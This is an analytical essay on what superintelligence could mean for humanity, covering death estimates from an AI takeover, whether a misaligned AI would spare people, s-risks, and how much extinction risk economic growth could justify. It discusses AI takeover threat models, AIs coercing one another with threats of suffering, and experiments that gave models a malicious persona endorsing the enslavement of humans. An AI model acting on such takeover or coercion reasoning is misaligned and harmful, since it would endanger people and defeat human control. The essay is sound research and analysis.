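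These examples show that slight concern doesn't guarantee a good life, but they are weaker evidence that people would die. Someone who tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated the help would usually try something else. An AI that cared about people's preferences might do the same, because most people would tell it clearly that they didn't want to be killed or replaced.

### Trade with people and with strangers

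An AI that doesn't care about people might still want something from them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) compares such an AI to a king who is too strong to overthrow. If the king takes everything this year, his subjects will produce less next year, so he may do better by taxing them.

In Thompson's model, let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year by taxing. Let δ be how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. The AI will tax people if

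δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. If the AI takes everything, it gets 40 more than it would from taxation this year, but 40 less in every later year. It will choose taxation if it values next year at least half as much as this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could keep backup copies of itself and live indefinitely.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI or escape to a rival AI that would take less, and the AI cares little about the future. Even then, people might refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI paid in advance. If the AI enslaved people, it would still have a reason to keep them healthy and productive.

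All this depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, one needs 26 hours of work and the other 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

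But the principle assumes that both countries will survive and keep their land. If a field can either feed a worker who produces $10 a day for the AI or power a machine that produces $1,000 a day, the AI gains more by taking the field than by trading with the worker. Patience could make this worse by giving the AI more reason to invest in replacing people. Thompson's limit on the harm would therefore disappear once the AI had a better use for the land and energy that keep people alive.

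Aliens who care about humans might offer the AI something in exchange for sparing us, or the AI might keep scans of human brains in case it meets such aliens later. Soares considers this plausible, but he doesn't think most people who ask why an AI would kill them are thinking of survival in an alien zoo.

Christiano and Greenblatt also mention acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other would respond. Suppose that in some other part of reality, humans keep control of AI. They could run simulations of AI systems that think they have just defeated humanity, and reward those that spare their simulated humans. A real AI that had just won might not be able to tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was, and the reward was worth a hundredth of everything it hoped to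 gain, the expected benefit of sparing people would be one part in 100 million of that total. That is ten times what it would give up if sparing them took one part in a billion.

These figures are only for illustration, and nobody knows how to estimate the real ones. Soares says that one version of this reasoning has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it. The people running the simulations would have many other uses for their resources, and the AI would have to take such arguments seriously before it was too late for us. Greenblatt himself, in an earlier comment on Soares's post, called it "totally insane" to depend on these reasons for survival.

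### Estimates of deaths in a takeover

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI had seized effectively all power, about half of everyone alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at 25 per cent. He describes these estimates as speculative.

| Cause | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | About 30% of people | 15% |
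| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people or change them drastically | A small share, with an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All causes | About 50% | About 25% |

The totals allow for overlap between the causes. If there is a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise about 35 per cent of people die, the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51 per cent.

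Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people depends heavily on slight kindness and trade. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI will have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small reason won't be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or in an industrial race with other AI systems. That leaves a 68 per cent chance that small reasons exist and are enough. After adjusting for the possibility that the AI cares a lot about people or doesn't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of them. But one reader of his post put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the chance that small reasons exist and are enough from 68 per cent to 12.

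Christiano likewise thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions. He thinks war between AI systems is a more likely cause than complete indifference. A few days' advantage could decide such a war, so an AI system might lose by sparing people, even if doing so would be only a tiny burden for AI systems as a group.

John Clark Levin (2026) expects superintelligence to kill either few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to kill them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, and an 8 per cent chance that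 it kills between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers extinction and futures in which a tiny fraction of humanity survives in something like a zoo. These figures include futures without an AI takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

His argument is weaker if an AI could disarm everyone almost instantly, since survivors would then pose little threat to it. He thinks an AI is unlikely both to do this and to care just enough to keep some people alive but not enough to prevent billions of deaths.

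### Survival without influence

An AI might kill 99 per cent of people and leave 80 million, enough for the species to survive. Or, if it had a slight interest in humans, it might keep a few thousand in a sanctuary. So even if we expect the species to survive, we can't conclude that most people now alive would.

Greenblatt's estimates also assume that people have already lost power, so humanity is disempowered even in the futures where nobody dies. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe, and says he hasn't thought much about whether humanity might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. One reader replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The difference between a 50 and a 99 per cent chance of death matters enormously to them, but very little to someone who thinks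 value grows in proportion to resources.

### What would settle the dispute

Most of the disagreement is about what motives training gives an AI. Today's systems often behave as if they care about people, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice. It may have learned that kindness earns approval, or it may have drives that produce kind behaviour only in familiar situations. Researchers would need to find out whether any concern for people remains when kindness earns no reward and the AI believes nobody is watching, and whether that concern survives further training and the AI's own attempts to improve itself.

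What the AI cares about also matters. Slight kindness would offer little protection if the AI preferred happier or more agreeable substitutes to real people. Soares's worry about such imitations would be less convincing if the AI consistently protected real people even when it could replace them.

Researchers could also study how an AI weighs a small concern against a large gain. An AI might spare Earth if it is willing to give up a little of its main goal for something it barely cares about, but it might not if it always chooses whatever gives it the most total value. Its patience matters too, because an AI that badly wants results this month would be less willing to accept a month's delay to spare Earth.

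These tests assume that an AI acts on stable preferences. Levin doubts this because he thinks current systems that defy people have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. If a superintelligence could do the same, it might kill people even when sparing them would take almost none of its resources and serve its goals better.

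## The view that outcomes can be far worse than extinction

Extinction may not be the worst possible outcome of superintelligence. An AI that spared people would benefit them only if their lives afterwards were worth living. If extinction scores 0, some futures score below 0, and writers on s-risks think they could score far below it.

### Fates worse than extinction

People often consider some lives worse than death. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying. They were mostly imagining these conditions, but where the law allows euthanasia, some people with severe illness choose to die. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that a whole civilisation could also end up in a state worse than not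 existing.

Their argument relies on how many minds the future could contain. By one estimate they cite, a single star could power 10²⁵ minds. If just one in a trillion of them were in agony, that would be ten trillion minds, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. So even if almost everyone was happy, there could be more suffering than in all of Earth's history.

So an s-risk isn't always a risk of something worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor use "astronomical suffering" for cases like the one above, where the victims may be a tiny minority. In a "net suffering" outcome, mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. The outcome is "pan-generational" if the miserable lives still outnumber the happy ones when we count everyone who will ever live. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept either of the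 first two in exchange for enough happiness elsewhere or later, but Sotala and Gloor say these utilitarians would want to avoid a pan-generational outcome under all circumstances.

### Suffering as a by-product

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses factory farming as a precedent for technology that makes human lives better while greatly increasing suffering. People killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, up from around 10 billion a year in 1970. Factory farming causes suffering even though that isn't the farmers' goal.

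A superintelligence might similarly create workers that suffer. Pain evolved because it makes animals avoid damage, and it may be the simplest way to make them do this. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might build pain into its robots or software if this made them work better. It might also leave out joy. According to one psychological theory, bad feelings trigger specific responses, such as running away, while good ones encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI might have little use for play in workers it designed to obey.

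Research could also cause suffering. An AI might simulate people to study their psychology, or simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common alien civilisations are. If the simulations were detailed enough for the creatures in them to be conscious, simulating evolution could repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

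Most of the victims would be software, and philosophers disagree about whether software can suffer. If it can't, most of this risk disappears, though people or AI systems could still spread wild animals, which can also suffer, to other planets. If even simple programs can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering would probably create huge numbers of suffering minds without noticing.

This mechanism would put humans at risk mainly if they lived as software. Bostrom points out that if scanned human minds had to compete for work, anxious ones might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such minds to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on happiness and productivity happening to go together.

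Even a well-meaning AI could cause this kind of suffering. Bostrom once estimated that humanity loses 10¹⁴ potential lives for each second it delays settling space. A utilitarian AI that took this estimate literally might build its spacecraft with software that suffers, because designing a painless alternative would take too long.

### Threats between AI systems

Suppose one AI wants to prevent suffering and another wants more galaxies. The second could threaten to create billions of tortured minds unless the first gives up some territory. The second AI doesn't care about suffering, and if the first gives in, nobody suffers. But a threat works best if the AI making it can't back down, so if the first AI refuses, the second may have to carry out its threat.

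Two AI systems could reach this point even if neither wanted a fight. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a hypothetical case in which two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may commit before learning that their demands total 120 per cent.

The victims would be whoever the threatened AI cares about. They could be humans, if it cares about humans, or minds that its rival creates in order to threaten them. This kind of threat wouldn't work on an AI that cared about nobody, so making an AI care about others also gives rivals a way to coerce it.

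DiGiovanni's organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is working on ways to make such conflicts less harmful without changing who wins. One is a "surrogate goal", where an AI designs its successor to object slightly more to something harmless, such as a certain kind of statue, than to suffering. A rival would then do better to threaten to build statues, and if the bargaining failed, it would build them instead of causing suffering. Another is for both sides to simulate a war and accept the result, which would help only if nobody in the simulation could suffer.

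DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to adopt such methods by default, but isn't confident of it. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. This rule is normally sensible, but it would prevent the AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed the humans. An AI might also refuse to take part if it suspected that its rival would make bigger demands once failure became less harmful.

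### Cruelty by those in power

People have often treated cruelty as entertainment, as the Romans did when they forced prisoners to fight as gladiators. Advanced technology could let a cruel ruler heal victims after each injury and keep them alive indefinitely, so their suffering might never end if the ruler's control were permanent.

*What is malevolence?* notes that sadism correlates with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). The Center on Long-Term Risk infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at gaining power. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show how many powerful people are sadists.

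The wish to punish may be a bigger danger than sadism because far more people have it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of those in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that humans should build a hell for the wicked if there wasn't one already. Agreeing with a survey statement is much easier than torturing someone, and many of these people might refuse to do it if they had the chance. A participant in the paper's online discussion argued that fanatics are more dangerous in this respect than conquerors who only want power, because such conquerors have no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

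A cruel person could create new victims as well as hurt existing humans. Sotala and Gloor imagine games full of conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt. They also consider an AI that gives everyone alive a galaxy and lets them do whatever they like with it. If one in a million people used theirs for torture, a population of eight billion would produce 8,000 such galaxies.

The cruel ruler could also be an AI. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and elsewhere trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code in up to half of cases, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. In a related experiment, a model trained to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture gave misaligned answers about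 16 per cent of the time. These models may only have been imitating a villain, and none of them had any power. Still, the experiments show that training can give a model a malicious character that nobody intended.

The Center on Long-Term Risk would much rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than malicious. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore gives more attention than before to how spite, sadism and a desire to punish might arise in AI.

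### Goals that narrowly miss human values

Most goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to torture them. But if an AI has learned almost exactly what people value, its goals do concern suffering, and a small mistake in them could lead it to cause suffering rather than prevent it.

The simplest such mistake is a reversed sign. If an AI is meant to maximise some measure of what humans value, a stray minus sign would make it seek whatever humans hate most. OpenAI once made a harmless version of this mistake. It meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model learn to produce as much of it as possible.

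An AI that does the exact opposite of what its developers want should be easy to catch while it is still weak, but subtler errors might last longer. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from human history could give too much weight to an idea like this and enforce it everywhere.

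Near misses mostly threaten humans and minds like ours, because those are the minds the AI would have learned to care about. They also complicate the case for alignment research, because going from no understanding of human values to a rough one could make extinction less likely but extreme suffering more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, although it also lists ways the work would help. Yudkowsky has proposed, as a safeguard, never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal wouldn't make it pursue anything worse than death.

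### Whether badness has a floor

These mechanisms could make the future worse than extinction, and Forethought argues that there is no limit in principle to how much worse. It describes a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

Suppose an infernotopia is certain unless someone uses a risky new technology. The technology would either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or make the infernotopia ten times larger. If you would use it only when the chance of the larger infernotopia was below about 10 per cent, you think that ten times as many victims is ten times as bad. Forethought finds this view fairly plausible. It also thinks that however bad an infernotopia is, a sufficiently larger one would be twice as bad.

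Many people feel differently about good futures. A utopia with ten times as many people doesn't seem anything like ten times as good, which suggests that goodness may have a ceiling. Forethought shows what happens if we combine a low ceiling on goodness with no floor on badness. Let an ordinary utopia in one solar system score 1, and suppose this is close to the ceiling. Let an infernotopia of the same size score −1. A civilisation from Earth could reach roughly 10²² star systems, so if they all became infernotopias, the future would score −10²². If p is the chance of this happening, and every other future in which humanity survives scores 1, the expected value of survival is

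(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10²²

This is negative if p is greater than about 1 in 10²². Nobody could be confident that the chance is smaller than that, so it seems humanity would do better to die out.

Forethought presents this conclusion as a problem for people who think that only goodness is bounded, not as a recommendation of extinction. The result depends heavily on how badness grows, as the table shows. Goodness has a ceiling of 1 in every row.

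| How badness grows with the number of star systems | Score of the worst case | Chance of the worst case that makes survival bad in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | −10²² | More than 1 in 10²² |
| With the square root of the number | −10¹¹ | More than 1 in 100 billion |
| Levels off at ten times the badness of one infernotopia | −10 | More than 1 in 11 |

For the result to be alarming, badness must keep growing as resources grow, though not necessarily in proportion. The result depends just as much on the ceiling on goodness. If goodness also grew in proportion to resources, a utopia in every star system would score 10²², and survival would be good in expectation as long as that utopia was more likely than the corresponding hell and the other possible futures were not bad on balance.

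It is also hard to justify the view that badness has no limit but goodness does. The natural reason for thinking that badness has no limit is that each extra victim suffers just as much, however many others there are. Each extra happy person also enjoys life just as much, so someone who accepts this reasoning for suffering needs a further argument to reject it for happiness.

The calculation also assumes that we should multiply even the tiniest probabilities by the value at stake. Many people would refuse to judge whether humanity should survive based on a 1 in 10²² chance. But they can't dismiss every such argument this way. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that a billionth of the star systems became infernotopias, the expected score would still be −10⁷ on the assumptions in the first row.

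### Whether the best and the worst are equally far from zero

If neither goodness nor badness has a low limit, it matters whether the worst outcomes are worse than the best are good. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers a future in which civilisations build computers to produce as much pleasure or pain as possible from each unit of energy. He calls the computers that produce pleasure "hedonium" and those that produce pain "dolorium". For someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, these computers could matter far more than all the humans and animals that ever live.

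Shulman assumes by default that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain. Our worst pain seems stronger than our greatest joy, but Shulman, like Forethought, thinks this may only reflect how evolution shaped animals. He says this difference is irrelevant to hedonium, whose designers could set pleasure to the maximum.

If he is right, even slight benevolence could make the future good on balance. Suppose a civilisation uses 2 per cent of its energy for hedonium and 1 per cent for dolorium. If each per cent counts as one unit, the total is 2 − 1 = +1. But if dolorium were five times as efficient as hedonium, the total would be 2 − 5 = −3.

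One reader of Shulman's post objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we should expect painful states to be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to bodily damage, but that artificial minds need not have this link. Another reader suggested that hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear together, because threatening to create dolorium is most useful against groups that care about pleasure and pain. The same reader thought competition might leave little of either, since civilisations that used their resources to reproduce would outgrow those that used them for pleasure.

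The philosopher Knutsson (2017) questions whether it is meaningful to compare how much pleasure and how much pain a joule of energy could produce. He asks whether a joule could produce more units of fear or more units of pride. Nobody can answer, because nobody has defined a unit of either, and he thinks pleasure and pain have the same problem. He also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. The most efficient hedonium might produce a vast amount of mild contentment, while the worst possible pain could still be far more intense than the greatest possible pleasure. Even if computers that produced pleasure and computers that produced pain were equally efficient to run, the ones that produced pain might be easier to build.

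The line between pleasure and pain is unclear. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* gives the example of a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 makes up for one of 0.3. But you could just as well call 1 neutral and treat everything lower as some degree of suffering. The program would behave the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from its behaviour which description is right.

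In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding argues that even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst pain, it wouldn't follow that the pleasure could make up for the pain. If it could, torturing some beings to give others enough pleasure would be right in principle. Vinding also doubts that evolution's bias toward intense pain will disappear. Such pain helped animals compete, and it might do the same for artificial minds if the future is competitive.

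The evolutionary explanation is a reason not to assume that joy must always be weaker than pain, but it doesn't show that they can be equally strong. Shulman's symmetry is an untested starting assumption.

### How much weight the worst outcomes deserve

The most common reason for optimism is that almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake. Forethought expects some future agents to try to maximise what is good, and far fewer to try to maximise what is bad. Sotala and Gloor discuss a similar argument, that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this argument, people use factory farms because they are the cheapest way to produce meat, and would switch to meat grown from cells if it were cheaper.

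This is a strong argument against expecting a universe full of dolorium. It is weaker against suffering as a by-product, which can occur without anyone wanting it and which a lazy civilisation will prevent only if doing so takes little effort. It also doesn't rule out threats, since an AI can threaten to cause suffering without wanting any.

Another objection is that all the probabilities are guesses. The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and that no particular path to them stands out as likely. It replies that the stakes are high, few people work on the problem, and preventing the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving utopia.

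Whether high stakes make up for low probability depends on how much worse than extinction the worst outcomes are. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which scores 0, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a hellish future, and that any other future scores 1. If the hellish future scores −1, it is twice as large a loss as extinction but a hundredth as likely, so extinction accounts for 50 times as much expected loss. The hellish future accounts for more only if it scores below −99. People who think the best and worst outcomes are equally far from zero will therefore usually worry more about extinction, unless they think a hellish future is at least half as likely as extinction.

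Some people who give extra weight to suffering believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others think that creating a miserable person is bad but failing to create a happy one is not. Classical utilitarians reject both views. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that nearly every moral view counts extreme suffering as bad, so preventing it is a relatively safe choice for someone unsure which view is right. But that person also has a reason to prevent extinction first, because survivors would have time to work out what matters. This reason is weaker in futures where AI has taken control, since the survivors couldn't act on what they learned.

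Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one of these risks without increasing the other. One idea is to give AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal is faulty. But a fallback goal of reducing suffering would give rival AI systems a reason to threaten to cause it.

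## How much the best outcome could be worth

How good the future could be depends on how much matter, energy and computing power a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use, and on whether value keeps growing with those resources or levels off. Whether it levels off also greatly affects how much risk people should accept in pursuing superintelligence.

### The accessible universe

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. No civilisation starting from Earth could affect anything further away than that, however intelligent it was. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region within this distance contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now in the observable universe.

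About three galaxies move out of reach every year, a tiny share of the total. Humanity would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies by waiting a million years before setting out, and about 20 per cent by waiting a billion. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by just one part in five billion.

Spacecraft would travel more slowly than light and so reach fewer galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) imagine probes that each carry a 30-gram machine able to build copies of itself from material it finds. The probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent, and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. These numbers are lower than Ord's partly because the probes coast and the expansion of space gradually slows them, and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright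 galaxies.

Energy would not be the main obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch 30-gram probes to every galaxy in range, if people first took Mercury apart and turned it into solar collectors. Nobody knows how to build a probe that light. If each probe weighed 500 tonnes, the launches could take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still very little time compared with the journey.

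All these distances depend on dark energy, which drives the expansion, staying constant. Ord says that if it doesn't, the limits could be very different. If it does, the expansion will keep accelerating, and *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that civilisations can't last forever in such a universe, though it leaves open a few exotic means of escape, such as sending information into other universes.

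### Computation and possible lives

If minds can run on computers, the number of possible minds depends on how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a physical system can change from one state to a clearly different one, and more energy allows faster changes. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses this limit to derive a maximum of 2E/πħ logical operations per second, where E is the computer's energy in joules and the constant ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴.

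One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc², so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach it. Ordinary laptops fall far short, mainly because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't used for computing.

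Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its 10¹³ stars supported ten billion biological humans, there would be 10²³ people at any time. If people lived as software, there could be far more. Pablo (2023), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the assumptions behind the larger estimate. One star could power 10⁴² computations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The number of minds running at once would be

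10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasted a century, that would also be the number of lives per century. It is 10¹⁵ times the biological estimate, but the difference matters only if software can have experiences.

The physical maximum is far higher than 10³⁸ minds, since at Lloyd's limit about 18 tonnes of matter could run all of them. No known engineering comes close to that limit, but present estimates of the best possible future could still be far too low.

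Waiting could raise the total further. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. In 500 billion years the radiation that fills space will be about a trillionth as warm as it is now, so the same energy could erase about a trillion times as many bits. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build a computer that works reliably in such cold, in which case other limits would apply first.

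### How soon growth would reach the limits

These resources are enormous, but steady growth would use them up quickly by cosmic standards. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power. The table shows Ord's figures for larger energy supplies and how long humanity's power use would take to match them.

| Energy supply | Watts | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
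| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 490 | 100 |
| All the Sun's light | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1,570 | 330 |
| All the light of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2,850 | 590 |
| All starlight in the accessible universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 3,900 | 810 |

The last figure in the third column is the number of years it would take to grow from 12 trillion to 4 × 10⁴⁶ at 2 per cent a year. That is an increase by a factor of 3.3 × 10³³, so the calculation is ln(3.3 × 10³³) ÷ ln(1.02) ≈ 3,900.

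Better energy sources would do little to change this. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. But even a thousand times as much energy would allow only another 350 years of growth at 2 per cent.

In practice, steady growth would have to end well before the last two rows, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If a civilisation spreads outwards at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so its annual growth rate after t years is about 3/t, or only 0.1 per cent after 3,000 years. An economy can also grow by getting more out of each joule, but Lloyd's limit eventually stops that for anything that requires computing.

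### Whether value levels off

Filling 10²² star systems with happy lives would be 10²² times as good as filling one only if value grows in proportion to resources. If value has a ceiling, the gain could be tiny. Forethought writes one version of bounded value as

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the well-being of each individual who ever exists, and f is a function that always rises but never passes a certain level. A simple example is f(W) = W/(W + 1), where W is total well-being and W = 1 means one solar system filled with happy people. One such solar system scores 0.5, nine score 0.9 and 99 score 0.99. Filling the other 10²² or so solar systems can add less than 0.01 in total.

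Bounded value agrees with many people's intuitions about gambles. One example is a choice between a guaranteed utopia in our solar system and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better, with painless extinction otherwise. Forethought suggests that, by common sense, nothing could be good enough to justify the gamble. But if value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.1 per cent chance of 10²² utopias is worth 10¹⁹ times as much as the guaranteed one. On the bounded formula, that chance is worth less than 0.001, compared with 0.5 for the guaranteed utopia.

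The same reasoning solves an old puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. If the value of the prizes to the player levels off towards a ceiling, the game is worth only a finite amount. A ceiling also protects people from being talked into giving up everything for a minuscule chance of a vast reward.

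The drawback is that the right choice can depend on populations we will never meet. Suppose we can either create one utopia for certain or take a 20 per cent chance of creating 100. If nobody else exists, the formula gives the certain option 0.5 and the gamble 0.2 × 100/101, or about 0.198, so we should choose the certain utopia. But if distant aliens already have 1,000 utopias, adding one more raises the score by about 0.000001, while the gamble raises it by about 0.000018 on average. The gamble is then about 18 times better, even though our own options are the same.

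Forethought finds it absurd that the lives of aliens or ancient peoples should affect what we ought to do today. It adds that if the universe contains a great deal of life, someone who believes in bounded value should act much like someone who doesn't, because a curve that is levelling off is almost straight over a small enough range. Bounded value then also gives less protection against long shots. Under the formula, if there are no aliens, one certain utopia is better than any gamble with less than a one-in-two chance of success. With 1,000 alien utopias in the background, that threshold falls to about one in 1,000.

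A ceiling supports the all-or-nothing view only if it lies within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving societies to get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. The view also requires that other groups not create too much that is bad, especially if there is no limit to how bad things can get.

### Infinite value

Infinite value would make outcomes much harder to compare. The universe beyond our reach may go on forever. If it contains infinitely many happy people, total well-being is already infinite, and adding a utopia wouldn't increase it. A ceiling on total value wouldn't help, because the total would already have reached it. We could instead compare only the differences our choices make, which would be finite if Ord's limits are right.

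If we could cause infinite value ourselves, expected value alone would give no reason to prefer a 99 per cent chance of it to a one-in-a-billion chance, because both have infinite expected value.

### Extinction risk and economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says these risk figures are made up and uses them to show how the answer depends on the value of getting richer.

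Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 per cent of annual consumption and a loss worth about 6 per cent (1 per cent of six times consumption), so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

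How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number called risk aversion, written γ. The benefit that a person gets each year from consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or ū + ln(c) if γ is exactly 1. Being dead scores 0, today's consumption counts as 1, and Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life today has the value given above.

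If γ is 1 and each year of AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, people should keep using the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, they should accept a 2 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, for any of these values of γ.

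When γ is greater than 1, even infinite wealth is worth only a limited amount. When γ is 2, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Life today scores 6, life with ten times today's consumption scores 6.9, and life with infinite consumption scores 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level forever, they should accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent, to become infinitely rich. Jones assumes they would get 2 per cent richer every year even without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7 per cent.

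That result comes from his second model, in which society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
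| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 2 or 3, living longer matters far more than getting richer, because a second car adds less to someone's life than the first, while another year of life gives them a whole year to enjoy everything they have.

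Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, on top of a death rate of 1 per cent, so an endless stream of years counts as 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, and that gain alone would justify a risk of 25 per cent. If Jones gives the future almost its full weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent when AI lengthens lives but falls towards zero when it doesn't.

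Jones's ceiling applies to how good consumption can make one person's life. It doesn't imply that the total value of the future has a ceiling, because in his model a million times as many people living at that ceiling would be a million times as good. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table gives.

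His figures also imply that a 40-year-old American values their life at about $10 million. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, they should be willing to pay about $100,000, or two and a half years of consumption.

### Extinction risk and longer lives

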